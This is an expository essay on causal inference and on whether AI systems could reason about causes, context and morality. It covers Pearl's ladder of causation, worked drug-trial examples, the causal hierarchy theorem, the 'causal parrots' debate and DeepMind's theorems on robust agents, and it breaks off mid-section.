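# Causal inference, context and moral judgment in future AI systems: what they would require and what would show them

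## What the claim says and the causal terms behind it

Causal inference means working out what causes what, and what would change if someone acted differently. People do it constantly, usually without noticing, as when a driver hears a new rattle and wonders what has come loose. Over the past few decades, statisticians and computer scientists have also built a formal theory of it, with its own notation and proofs about which questions a given body of evidence can settle. In writing on artificial intelligence, causal inference tends to appear as part of a larger forecast that advanced systems will understand context, infer causes, plan logically in any domain and make moral judgments, all in the way people do.

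That is five claims in one sentence, and a system could satisfy some of them while failing the rest.

### The parts of the claim

Understanding context means taking account of the surrounding facts that change what a sentence means or what an action is likely to do, including facts that nobody listed beforehand. *How IBM Sees The Future Of Artificial Intelligence* (Satell, 2019) describes two failures of the systems of the time. One program could identify a dog but could not recognize that a family was playing Frisbee with it, and a conversational program treated each statement as if nothing had come before. Chatbots now keep track of a conversation, and many can also describe the Frisbee game, so the claim is interesting only if "context" means something harder than this.

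In causal inference, a system may draw conclusions from an account of what causes what, or it may have to discover the causes itself from data or its own experiments. Success at the first task is weak evidence that a system can do the second.

Planning means comparing the likely results of different actions before taking one. In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie imagine a tribe preparing for a mammoth hunt. The hunters change the number of men in their mental picture from eight to nine and work out the odds again without rethinking everything else. Planning is a causal task because it requires predicting what each action would cause. The words "in any domain" add a requirement for breadth. Tax software doesn't meet it, because it reasons logically through the tax code but can do nothing outside it.

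A moral judgment is a verdict on what someone ought to do, or on who deserves blame for what happened. The claim here also has a weaker reading, that a system produces acceptable verdicts (moral performance), and a stronger one, that it produces them because of the morally relevant considerations (moral competence).

"The way people do" refers to how a system gets its results and, on some readings, what it experiences while getting them. American Mensa's *A Brave New Intelligence*, a popular essay by the futurist Richard Yonck, covers context, common sense (a dropped egg smashes, an elephant will not fit through the front door) and causality. It ends with the question of whether machines will ever experience the world as we do. Tests of planning or causal reasoning do not directly address that question.

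### Where the claim comes from

The claim took shape between 2017 and 2019, and the people who shaped it did not all mean the same thing.

The contextual part of the claim owes most to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. John Launchbury, who directed its Information Innovation Office, divided the history of AI into three waves in Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). In the first wave, experts wrote the rules by hand, as in tax software. Second-wave programs learn statistical patterns from data. They distinguish faces very well, but Launchbury thought they had little capacity to reason and no grasp of the context of their own tasks. A third-wave system would build explanatory models of what it perceives. Launchbury illustrated the difference with handwriting recognition. A second-wave program needs 50,000 examples or more to recognise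 characters reliably, whereas a program with a model of how the hand moves to form each digit might need one or two. Prabhakar's *Powerful But Limited*, a set of slides from her time as DARPA's director, uses the same three waves and includes planning in reasoning, which it describes as the ability "to plan and to decide".

In September 2018, DARPA announced "AI Next", a campaign of more than $2 billion over several years for new and existing programs, under the heading of "contextual adaptation" (DARPA, 2018). Steven Walker, by then the director, wanted machines that could reason and communicate in a human-like way, recognise new situations and adapt to them. His announcement does not mention moral judgment.

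IBM's researchers discussed context, causes and ethics together. In December 2018 Dario Gil, the chief operating officer of IBM Research, forecast that better causal modelling would move AI from questions about what happened to questions about what would happen, according to insideHPC's *IBM Publishes Compendium of Ai Research Papers* (2018). Jeff Welser, who directed an IBM laboratory in California, said in SiliconANGLE's *IBM on what’s coming in AI* (2018) that "AI today is really bad at determining causation." He pointed out that a rooster's crow accompanies the sunrise but does not cause it, while a switch does turn on a light.

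A month later John Smith, a manager at IBM Research, told Satell that his group was working on how to infer causes from large sets of data. Satell's article then turns to ethics. It raises the trolley problem (whether to divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five) and notes that the makers of self-driving cars may have to encode an answer to something like it. But most of the discussion concerns the people around the machine: who is accountable for a decision that a program supported, whether the training data are biased, and whether anyone can see how the program reached its answer. Smith wanted a tool that people could trust, which is a much smaller ambition than a machine that judges right and wrong for itself, but people who repeat the claim often confuse the two.

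Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA who won the 2011 Turing Award largely for his work on reasoning with probabilities, did tie causal reasoning to moral agency. In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (May 2018), he dismissed the achievements of deep learning as "just curve fitting" and argued that a machine needs a model of its environment to behave intelligently in it. He suggested that the first evidence of free will in robots would be robots telling each other "You should have done better", because the remark presupposes that the other robot could have acted otherwise. He also expected that robots could be evil, and that the sign would be a robot consistently ignoring whichever parts of its software maintain the norms of society.

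Pearl offered no experiment for this, and a robot could conceivably say the sentence about doing better without any reasoning behind it. But he did connect the moral part of the claim to the causal part, because blaming someone for an outcome usually requires thinking about what would have happened had they acted differently.

### Language models, agents and world models

Welser and Launchbury were mostly talking about image classifiers and similar pattern recognisers. People who repeat the claim now have language models in mind. A language model is a neural network trained first to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions and to reason.

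An agent is a system that chooses actions toward a goal and observes their results. A language model becomes part of an agent when a surrounding program lets it run code, search the web or operate a computer, and feeds the results back to it. This makes a large difference for causal inference, because an agent can try something and see what follows, whereas a system that only reads must rely on what other people tried and wrote down.

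A world model is an internal model that predicts how an environment changes, including in response to actions. Predicting the effects of actions matters most here. A program can forecast tomorrow's weather from today's readings without representing anything anyone might do.

Hutson (2021), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, describes a case in which this gap could have led to deaths. An algorithm trained on hospital data recommended against admitting pneumonia patients with asthma because they had fared better than those without it. They had done better because they received extra medical attention, which the recommendation would have taken away. The finding was a sound prediction about patients under the existing rules but a bad basis for changing those rules. The case is also an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system is trained and those in which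 it is used. Here the algorithm's own advice would have caused the shift.

### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects. Pearl (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, uses a sprinkler. The season affects whether the sprinkler is on and whether it rains, the sprinkler and the rain each make the ground wet, and wet ground is slippery:

Season → Sprinkler → Wet → Slippery
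Season → Rain → Wet

An arrow records a judgment about which variable responds to which, and statistics alone may not be enough to make that judgment. With only two variables, Fire → Smoke and Smoke → Fire can fit the same table of frequencies equally well. We can tell them apart because putting out the fire stops the smoke, while clearing the smoke leaves the fire burning.

A structural causal model goes further than the graph. It gives each variable a rule that produces its value from its causes and from chance. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, write the rule for variable number i as

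vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ)

where paᵢ stands for the values of the variable's parents in the graph (its direct causes) and uᵢ for background factors that lie outside the model. The complete model consists of the background factors, the variables inside the model, the functions f, and a probability distribution over the background factors. The arrow in the formula is a one-way assignment, as in a computer program. One cannot turn it round and solve for the cause, as one would with an equation in algebra.

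An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside the system. Representing it means replacing the rule that normally produces X with the constant x and leaving every other rule alone. This removes the arrows into X from the graph. Observing that the sprinkler is on is evidence that the season is dry and that it has probably not rained, but turning it on by hand is evidence of neither.

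Most problems in practice come from two kinds of variable, confounders and colliders. A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate. For example, season affects both sprinkler use and rain, so the two are inversely correlated over the year although neither affects the other. Within a single season the correlation vanishes. A collider is a variable with two or more causes, and selecting cases by its value can make those causes correlate even if they are otherwise independent. Sprinkler and rain both cause wet ground. Within one season they are independent, but they become correlated if one looks only at days when the ground is wet, because on a wet day with the sprinkler off it has very likely rained. Looking only at slippery days has a similar effect, because wet ground causes slipperiness.

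Adjusting for a confounder removes a misleading correlation, but adjusting for a collider creates one, so "control for everything you can measure" is bad advice. A table of data doesn't label variables as confounders or colliders, although patterns of independence in it can sometimes rule out some of the possible graphs.

### The ladder of causation

In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions about causes into three levels, which he and Mackenzie call the ladder of causation.

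Association, the lowest level, is about seeing, as in "What does a symptom tell us about a disease?" It is written as the ordinary conditional probability P(y | x), the probability of y given that we observe x. Intervention is about doing, as in "If I take aspirin, will my headache go away?" It is written as P(y | do(x)). The top level is the counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. For example, I took aspirin and my headache went away, but would it have gone away anyway? Pearl writes this as P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y had X been x, given that in fact X was x′ and the outcome was y′. Many such questions are about the actual cause of a particular event, as opposed to what causes such events in general.

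Anyone who can answer every counterfactual question about a system can also answer questions about interventions and associations. But observations alone do not determine the effects of interventions, and experiments alone do not determine the answers to counterfactual questions.

Pearl and Mackenzie illustrate the levels with an example that needs no probabilities. A court orders an execution, a captain signals, and two soldiers, A and B, fire; either shot is enough to kill. If we see A fire, we can conclude that B fired too, because both follow the same signal. If A instead fires on his own initiative, the prisoner dies, but we no longer have a reason to think that B fired. If the prisoner has already died in a normal execution, we can conclude that he would have died even if A had held his fire, because B would still have shot him. All these answers come from one graph and a few rules.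 In the records of past executions, either all of these events happened or none did, so someone with only those records could not work out what A's refusal would have changed.

### One drug, three levels

Such certainty is rare in medicine, and numbers make the difference between the levels easier to see. The figures below are invented but follow the pattern of one of Pearl's examples.

Half of the patients with some disease are mild cases and half are severe. Doctors tend to keep the drug for the patients who are worst off, so 20% of the mild cases get it and 80% of the severe ones. Among mild cases, 90% recover with the drug and 80% without it. Among severe cases, 50% recover with it and 40% without. For 1,000 patients the counts are these:

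| | Got the drug | Of these, recovered | Did not get it | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (500) | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| Severe (500) | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

The recovery rate is ten points higher with the drug among both mild and severe cases, but fourteen points lower in the bottom row, which combines them. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The bottom row correctly describes the association between the drug and recovery. If all we know about a patient is that she got the drug, we should expect her to recover with probability 58%, and if all we know is that she didn't, 72%. The probability is lower for patients who got the drug because they are more likely to be severe cases.

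To see where the 58% comes from, write it as an average over mild and severe cases:

P(recovery | drug) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.18 + 0.40 = 0.58

The weights, 0.2 and 0.8, are the shares of mild and severe cases among the people who got the drug. Among those who did not, the shares are reversed, which gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. The comparison is therefore between a mostly severe group and a mostly mild one.

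Now suppose that a health authority gives the drug to everyone. The graph has three arrows: Severity → Drug, Severity → Recovery and Drug → Recovery. The intervention deletes Severity → Drug, because doctors no longer decide who gets it. It does nothing to severity itself, so the people who take the drug are now the whole population, half of them mild and half severe. We keep the recovery rates and change the weights:

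P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70

P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60

The drug raises recovery from 60% to 70%. In general, when a measured variable Z accounts for all the confounding between X and Y,

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over the values z

which is the adjustment formula. Ordinary conditioning would have P(z | x) where this formula has P(z), and that is the whole difference between seeing and doing in this example. A randomised trial reaches the same result by another route. If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, severity can no longer influence the choice, and a large enough trial would find recovery rates close to 70% and 60%.

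The calculation used only observational data, so it needed the graph's assumptions to climb the ladder. The graph assumes that severity is the only common cause of treatment and recovery, which the data in the table cannot test. If doctors also favoured younger patients, and younger patients recover more easily, the 70% and 60% would be wrong, and a million more records of the same three variables would not reveal the mistake. Or suppose that severity was recorded after treatment, and that the drug itself had turned mild cases into severe ones. Severity would then be part of how the drug affects recovery, so adjusting for it would be wrong. The right figures for the overall effect would be the raw 58% and 72%, which would reverse the advice to the health authority even though the table is the same.

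Confounding can also make a drug look better than it is. In an example that Bareinboim and colleagues construct, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones, but survival would be 25% if everyone took the drug and 40% if no one did. The doctors prescribe the drug for a symptom that happens to occur with natural resistance to the disease.

### A question about one patient

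One of the 1,000 patients had a severe case, did not get the drug, and did not recover. Would she have recovered if she had gotten it?

We know that she failed to recover without the drug, so the chance that she would have recovered with it may differ from 50%, the recovery rate of all severe cases on the drug. To take this into account, we can sort severe cases into four types by how they would respond with and without the drug. Some recover either way, some recover only with the drug, some recover only without it (the drug harms them), and some don't recover either way. Since 50% recover with the drug, the first and second types add up to 50%. Since 40% recover without it, the first and third types add up to 40%. The figures give us no other constraints, and these two don't determine the size of each type.

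If the drug harms nobody, then 40% of severe cases recover with or without it, 10% recover only with it and 50% never recover. Our patient is among the 60% who do not recover without the drug, and 10 of those 60 would have recovered with it, so the answer is about 17%. Suppose instead that no patient would recover both with and without the drug. Then 50% recover only with it, 40% only without it and 10% never, so the answer is 50 out of 60, or about 83%. Both suppositions fit the figures in the table, and they would produce identical results in a randomised trial of any size, because nobody can see both outcomes for the same patient.

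The gap is wide enough to matter in a lawsuit. According to Pearl, a court in a civil case may ask whether the injury would more likely than not have been avoided if the defendant had acted differently. If our patient sued the doctor who withheld the drug, these numbers would be compatible with either a clear yes or a clear no to that question.

Only knowledge of how the drug works can close the gap. If pharmacologists established that it never prevents a recovery, the answer would be 17%. In Bareinboim and colleagues' own example, the corresponding figure is about 2%, meaning that about 2% of the patients who died untreated would have lived with the drug. They can compute this only because they wrote down every rule in the model, including how the hidden resistance affects survival.

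There are four main views on what a machine would need to deal with questions like these. One is that it must contain an explicit causal model, because data alone do not determine what an intervention would do or what would have happened otherwise. A rival view is that any agent that can act well under changing conditions will have learned a causal model, even if its designers did not put one in. A third is that a system must learn causes by perceiving the world and acting in it, and cannot learn them from descriptions alone. The most sceptical view is that no fixed model, causal or otherwise, can capture context, because what is relevant changes with the situation.

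## The view that machines need an explicit causal model

Pearl, Bareinboim and others in the causal-modelling tradition hold that a machine needs a model of what causes what, whether people supply it or the machine builds and tests its own. Their case rests on a theorem about what data can determine. Most of the disagreement is about what the theorem implies for machines, especially those that learn from text.

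### The causal hierarchy theorem

Every set of data comes from some true structural causal model, which nobody can see directly. Bareinboim and colleagues ask how far knowledge at one level of the ladder of causation determines the answers at the levels above. Two models agree at a level if they give the same answer to every question at that level. A higher level "collapses" to a lower one if every model that agrees with the true model at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher one. If interventions collapsed to associations, people could learn the effect of every action from enough observations, without experiments.

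According to the causal hierarchy theorem, this almost never happens. To make "almost" precise, Bareinboim and colleagues assume a finite number of variables, each with a finite number of values. A finite list of probabilities then determines the answers to all counterfactual questions, so each model can be treated as a point in a space with finitely many dimensions (models with the same list share a point). The points where any collapse occurs have measure zero, as does a line drawn across a square. The line contains infinitely many points but has no area, and a dart thrown at random has zero probability of hitting it.

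"Almost always" therefore refers to volume in a space of possible models, not to how often real systems are exceptions. Interventions never collapse to associations, because for every model there is another that produces the same observations but has different effects. Counterfactuals sometimes collapse to interventions. If everyone who takes a drug recovers and nobody recovers without it, we can learn from a trial what would have happened to any given patient. People build many devices, such as light switches, to be this predictable. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes a collapse of all three levels for a language model's own outputs, at least for questions that condition only on the model's starting input. That result concerns what the model would have written, not whether it understands the effects of drugs.

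The theorem also does not establish how large the gap between levels is. Suppose that 99% of patients in a randomised trial recover with a drug and 1% recover without it. The chance that an untreated patient who failed to recover would have recovered with the drug must then be between about 99% and 100%. The trial cannot determine the exact figure, but few people would need it. For the severe cases discussed earlier, the range was 17% to 83%.

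*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that no general assumption that would license all counterfactual inferences can be verified statistically, even with experiments. This follows from its version of the theorem, which uses a different notion of negligible size.

Causal inference from observations remains possible, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as ruling it out. The theorem requires knowledge at the level of the question or higher, in addition to the data. Pearl likes to quote the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's version, "No causes in, no causes out." Researchers who prefer other formalisms agree on this point. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, start from the premise that causal conclusions need assumptions beyond those of an analysis of associations.

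### Models that data cannot tell apart

Suppose X is a fair coin flip and Y copies X nine times out of ten. Now suppose the reverse, that Y is the fair coin flip and X copies Y nine times out of ten. Either way, both variables are 1 in 45% of cases, both are 0 in 45%, and they differ in 10%, so no amount of data of this kind can distinguish the two arrangements. But if someone sets X to 1 from outside, the probability that Y is 1 will be 0.9 if Y copies X, and 0.5 if X copies Y.

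Measuring a third variable does not always help. Bareinboim and colleagues compare the chain X → Z → Y with its reverse, Y → Z → X. If each link makes a copying error 10% of the time, the two chains produce the same joint distribution over all three variables, and therefore the same pattern of independence. Setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.82 in the first chain but has no effect on Y in the reverse chain.

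This problem changed the direction of Pearl's career. He had become known for his work on Bayesian networks, diagrams that encode which variables are independent of each other, and he had believed that probabilities could express everything people know, including causes. As Bayesian networks, the two chains fit the same data equally well, but they imply different results when someone acts.

A cause can also be uncorrelated with its effect. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a model with four equal groups of patients. One group never recovers, one recovers only with the drug, and two recover regardless. The drug goes to the group that never recovers and to one of the groups that always do. Half of the treated patients recover, as do half of the untreated ones, so the drug looks useless, even though 75% of all patients would recover if everyone took it.

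A randomised trial would detect that effect but can miss others. Suppose one fair coin, X, decides whether a patient gets a treatment, and another, U, represents a hidden trait. Y = 1 means the patient survives. In one model, Y = U, so the treatment does nothing. In the other, Y = X xor U, so patients survive when X and U differ.

| Hidden trait | If Y = U | If Y = X xor U |
|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | Dies with or without treatment | Survives only with treatment |
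| U = 1 | Survives with or without treatment | Survives only without treatment |

Under either model, half of the patients in each arm of the trial survive, however many people take part. If Y = U, a patient who got the treatment and died had a trait of 0 and would have died without it too. If Y = X xor U, her trait was 1 and the treatment killed her, because she would have lived without it.

In the 2025 technical report *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, Yang and Bareinboim point out that experimenters can sample some counterfactual quantities directly. One is the probability of an outcome under a given diet among people who would naturally have followed a different one. Roughly speaking, the experimenter finds out which diet each person was going to follow and then assigns one at random. But no randomised experiment can reveal the proportion of people for whom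 a treatment is both necessary and sufficient for recovery, which is where the two coin models differ.

### Pearl's argument about machine learning

Pearl applied this reasoning to machines in 2018, two years before the general theorem appeared. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) describes a learning system as adjusting its parameters to improve some measure of performance on observed data. Some researchers objected that deep learning is more than curve fitting because it tries to avoid fitting the data too closely. Pearl replied that if the measure refers only to the observed data, the results depend only on the distribution of those data, whichever measure is chosen, and that distribution doesn't determine what an intervention would do. He told *Quanta Magazine* that this was "a mathematical fact, not opinion." He also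 told Richard Marshall, in an interview for *3:AM*, that statistics and big data "cannot answer ANY causal question".

For example, he asks what would happen if a shop doubled the price of a product. The shop may have sales figures from a time when the price was that high, but perhaps it was high then because supplies were short everywhere. Customers could react quite differently to a shop that simply charges more.

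Pearl's remedy was an "inference engine" that takes in a question, some data and a graph of causal assumptions. It uses the graph to derive a formula that would answer the question, then estimates the formula's value from the data. Pearl thinks deep learning is very good at the estimation step. If the assumptions don't permit an answer, the engine reports failure. For the earlier graph of severity, drug and recovery, it would return the adjustment formula, an estimate, and a warning that the data cannot test the graph because an arrow joins every pair of variables.

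An explicit model also helps with actions that nobody has tried. People once thought that bad air from swamps caused malaria. Records of who lived near swamps and who fell ill fit that theory and the mosquito theory about equally well, but a traveller who believes in bad air will pack a breathing mask instead of a mosquito net. Pearl makes a similar point about changes in the environment. Someone who knows the mechanisms can revise the one that has changed and keep the rest, but correlations alone do not show which of them the change will affect.

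Pearl takes a historical analogy from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Babylonian astronomers predicted events in the sky more accurately than the Greeks, but the Greeks had a picture of how the world was arranged, though a wild one that included tubes of fire with holes in them. Pearl credits the habit of forming such pictures with leading Eratosthenes to measure the radius of the earth. He predicted that people would program the first models for machines, and that machines would later propose their own and refine them against evidence.

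The argument is strong for a system that passively observes the variables it is later asked about, but it was always weaker for systems that act. In the table that introduces the hierarchy, Bareinboim and colleagues give reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) as the example of machine learning at the level of intervention. The argument also relies on training data being measurements, such as prices, symptoms or pixels, whereas language models learn mostly from things people have written.

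### Pearl's revision in 2023

In September 2023, Mackenzie asked his co-author, Judea Pearl, whether ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his assessment (*Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, 2023). Pearl said that they had, and that he had needed to reconsider his proof because he had overlooked the possibility that the training text would itself contain causal information. He said the restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore because the data is text", which may contain information about interventions and counterfactuals.

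A language model's training text might report that 70% of patients assigned to a drug recovered, compared with 60% of those assigned to a placebo. The model is trained to predict this sentence like any other, but the sentence reports the result of an intervention that someone else carried out. The theorem limits what anyone could work out from passive records of the same patients, not what a reader can learn from a report of the trial.

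Pearl tried ChatGPT on the firing squad puzzle from *The Book of Why*, asking what would have happened if one soldier had refrained from shooting. It first replied that shooting people is dangerous. After several rounds of prompting, it answered correctly and added that this was a case of "overdetermination". Pearl gave the answer an A+. The result is hard to interpret as evidence because the puzzle had been in print for five years and may have been in the training data, and because the correct answer depended on Pearl spelling out assumptions that the story already implied.

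He kept several of his objections. ChatGPT, he said, has no causal model of its own into which it could fit new knowledge, so if you ask about a problem with the same structure, say about inoculations, you have to start prompting from scratch. He put reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths". A program that has played many games of chess can learn that one move leads to checkmate more often than another, but it can infer nothing about a third move that it hasn't tried. Nor can it work out what doing both A and B would achieve from having done each separately. (Chess is an odd choice of example, since strong chess programs look ahead using the rules of the game, and the rules are a complete model of what each move does to the board.)

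In a 2024 episode of the Causal Bandits Podcast, *Free Will, LLMs & Intelligence*, Pearl distinguished between learning a model of the world from data and copying one from someone who already has it. He said language models copy, so the ladder of causation doesn't constrain them. When a question matches nothing in their training text, he said, they mix the models of many authors into a "salad of rumors". He said he did not know how this mixing works and thought researchers would have to experiment with it.

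By early 2026, at least in other people's summaries, he sounded more like he had in 2018. The published summary of a January interview, Making Sense with Sam Harris' *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), attributes to him the view that the ladder sets mathematical limits on language models that more data and computing power cannot remove. A February blog post, *scaling wont get you to agi* (2026), reproduces an account of his argument about hospitals. In that account, a language model gets what doctors wrote about treatments rather than the raw data, and the doctors already had a theory of the disease, so the model learns "from the map, not the territory."

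His position may be more consistent than it looks. A system can repeat causal knowledge from text without being able to produce new causal knowledge from measurements, and the ladder still applies to the measurements. But the hospital example is outdated, because an agent built on a language model can open the hospital's raw data and analyse them with code. The same theorem then limits the agent and a human statistician, and both can bring assumptions from their reading.

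### The causal parrots argument

Pearl's remarks about copying resemble an argument by Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) in *Causal Parrots*. They define a "meta SCM", a structural causal model whose variables encode causal facts about other structural causal models. One variable might record whether aspirin relieves headaches. Because writers know that it does, the words "aspirin relieves headaches" appear often, and a language model can learn the pattern like any other correlation between words. It will then answer correctly when asked whether aspirin relieves headaches, without using any causal reasoning.

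Zečević and colleagues state flatly that language models "cannot be causal", but they only conjecture that the models' successes come from reciting causal knowledge, as a parrot would. They report that their experiments supported this conjecture, and that the models of the time were weak even at reciting.

The conjecture as stated doesn't distinguish a system that has memorised particular causal exercises from one that has learned the general rule for solving them. Training text includes textbooks and worked exercises that give a causal graph, a question about it and a derivation of the answer. The relation between the description and the correct answer is therefore also a correlation among causal statements. A system that has memorised some of these exercises deserves to be called a parrot, but one that has learned the rule could solve problems about graphs that nobody has ever drawn, which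 is more than reciting. The conjecture is also hard to refute with ordinary questions, because the training text is so large that it might contain almost any correct answer.

*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) offers a more technical reason for doubt. A language model calculates the probability of a text word by word, each conditional on the words before it:

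P(w₁, w₂, w₃, …) = P(w₁) P(w₂ | w₁) P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) …

A causal graph without hidden common causes breaks up the probability of a set of events differently, with each variable conditional only on its direct causes:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa₁) × … × P(vₙ | paₙ)

The paper concludes that language models capture correlations between words instead of causal relations, because the order of words in a sentence need not follow the order of causes. That reason isn't enough to establish the conclusion, since a doctor also explains a diagnosis one word at a time, and the order of the words doesn't show what reasoning produced them. The paper is more useful for the weaknesses it predicts. If it is right, a model's causal answers should depend on the order in which a text mentions events, how far apart they appear, and how much irrelevant detail surrounds them.

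*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) also accepts that a language model has not learned about causes through experiments, but reaches a more favourable conclusion. It argues that scientists' writing about causes reflects real causal structure because scientists understand that structure, so a model trained on their work acquires reasonable first guesses about how the variables in a system relate. The model presumably acquires the scientists' mistakes too.

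Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, goes further and argues that training on text resembles the experimental method. An experimenter varies one circumstance at a time to see whether it makes a difference. During training, a language model encounters an enormous number of word sequences in different contexts, and it can learn which changes in the words make a difference to what follows. Pietsch thinks Pearl's framework does not easily explain how language models learn causal structure this way. But an experimenter decides what to vary, while the words in training text vary for the writers' own reasons, which can act as confounders. If doctors mention a drug mainly when describing very sick patients, the word for the drug will tend to precede bad outcomes, whatever the drug does.

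### What the theorem leaves open

The causal hierarchy theorem concerns what can be inferred from a given body of information. For example, measurements of patients cannot establish the effects of untried treatments without added assumptions. The theorem gives no reason to think that a system trained on text lacks those assumptions. A system that can act may also learn the effects of interventions by carrying them out.

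The theorem also does not require the knowledge to take any particular form. A graph on paper, a set of equations or a pattern in the weights of a neural network would all satisfy it. The claim that the model must be explicit therefore needs separate support, and Pearl's better reasons for it are practical. People can inspect an explicit model, revise one part of it at a time, and apply it to combinations of actions that nobody has tried.

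Wu and Yu (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, similarly separate Pearl's critique of AI from his causal theory. They argue that Pearl's opponents in 2018 thought all knowledge lies in the data, and that he overlooked a kind of causal reasoning that draws on knowledge already recorded in text. In their view, GPT-4's performance on causal questions therefore refuted his critique, but not the mathematics of structural causal models or the proposal to equip machines with an inference engine.

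Wu and Yu overstate Pearl's concession when they write that he admitted his idea of the ladder was wrong. In the 2023 interview he withdrew the ladder's restrictions for text but kept using its levels to describe reinforcement learning. "Refuted" is also too strong for the critique as a whole, because high scores on causal questions do not test his claims about transfer and combination. But they are right that needing someone to draw the graph is a serious practical weakness of structural causal models. Several graphs usually fit the same data, important variables may be unmeasured, and experts have blind spots. Wu and Yu suggest that language models could propose candidate graphs and criticise the ones people draw, while the formal methods do the calculation. They also raise the more radical possibility that causal inference is itself a very abstract kind of pattern recognition.

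### Predictions that could fail

Pearl's remaining objections imply that a system without a causal model should fail at some tasks, such as transferring a solution to a new setting with the same causal structure. If such a system solves the firing squad problem, it should do much worse when the problem is about a hospital where one signal starts two backup generators, either of which can keep the lights on. Replacing the soldiers with meaningless letters is a harder version of the same test. When Pearl asked about this in 2024, the host of the Causal Bandits Podcast told him that language models performed much worse with letters. But people also find abstract versions harder, so a drop in accuracy is informative only in comparison with people, or with the same system's performance on other abstract problems.

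Testing combined interventions requires more care, because a causal graph alone may not determine the result. Imagine a lamp that is off, with two switches that are both down. Flipping either switch turns the lamp on. If the switches are wired in parallel, flipping both also turns it on, but if they are the kind found at opposite ends of a corridor, flipping both leaves it off. Both arrangements have the same graph, with an arrow from each switch to the lamp, and the same results for each switch on its own. A person couldn't predict the result of flipping both without knowing the wiring either. A fair test must provide enough information to determine the combined effect, and the combination itself must be absent from the training data.

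The useful tests of the parrots argument are cases where recall and reasoning give different answers. An examiner can invent a world in which a familiar cause has the opposite effect, or make up new substances and organisms and state the rules they follow. A parrot should fall back on what is usually true, or guess. Pearl prefers small problems like these to large benchmarks about subjects such as COVID-19, because with four variables he knows the right answer.

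A system that passed all these tests would refute the claim that language models only repeat what they have read. Depending on how it passed, it might still vindicate the broader view that machines need an explicit causal model. If it wrote down a graph, deleted the arrows into the variable to be changed and calculated the result, it would be using an explicit causal model that it had built itself. In 2018, Pearl expected that machines would eventually build such models.

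## The view that capable agents learn causal models anyway

Pearl expected people to write the first causal models for machines. According to a rival view, people don't need to, because any agent that keeps making good decisions as its surroundings change must have learned what causes what in them, however its engineers built or trained it.

A precursor of this view is the "good regulator theorem", which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. It shows roughly that an ideal regulator responds to each state of a system in a fixed way. People often summarise it as the much stronger claim that anything able to control a system must be a model of that system. But a regulator that gives the same response to every state can satisfy the theorem, so a heater that is always off could count as a model of a house that never needs heating. Two papers from Google DeepMind, in 2024 and 2025, prove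 something closer to the popular summary.

### Good decisions after every change

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a single decision, which does not affect the circumstances that determine whether the decision was good. A program that labels X-rays is in this position, because its label does not affect whether the patient has a tumour. So is a doctor who sorts patients by risk, but a robot that moves boxes is not. This is an odd starting point for a theory of agents, because most agents exist to change things. Richens and Everitt expect their proofs to extend to agents that do, but they have not done so.

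The environment then changes, which is called a distribution shift. Richens and Everitt use changes they call local interventions, which alter a variable by a rule that refers only to that variable's own value. The rule might fix the variable at one value, add 5 to it, or swap yes and no. Curing an infection only in patients with a fever is not a local intervention, because the rule refers to a second variable. If infections cause fevers, that rule would make each depend on the other, so one would need to know the causal graph to tell whether the rule made sense. The change can also be a mixture, in which chance decides which of several local interventions takes place. The agent knows what has changed but cannot practise under the new conditions. Its regret is how far its expected result falls short of the best possible one.

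Suppose the agent decides perfectly after every local intervention and every mixture of them, and no single decision is best in all environments (otherwise it could ignore the environment). By Theorem 1, its decisions then determine the whole causal graph, with all the probabilities, for every variable that affects its success. Someone who knows the agent's goal and the list of variables could reconstruct the graph by watching its decisions. As with the causal hierarchy theorem, there are exceptions of measure zero. For example, one variable might affect how widely another varies but not its average, and the agent might care only about the average.

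Theorem 2 extends the result to imperfect agents. If an agent's regret always stays below some small bound, its decisions determine an approximate causal model, with errors in the probabilities that grow in proportion to the bound. The reconstructed graph may lack some weak arrows but contains no false ones. Theorem 3 proves the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions after any such change, for any goal defined on the same variables. In this class of tasks, then, adapting to these changes takes the same information as knowing the causes.

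### How a decision reveals a probability

The proof recovers a causal graph and its probabilities from an agent's yes-or-no decisions by changing the environment gradually and finding the point at which the best decision flips.

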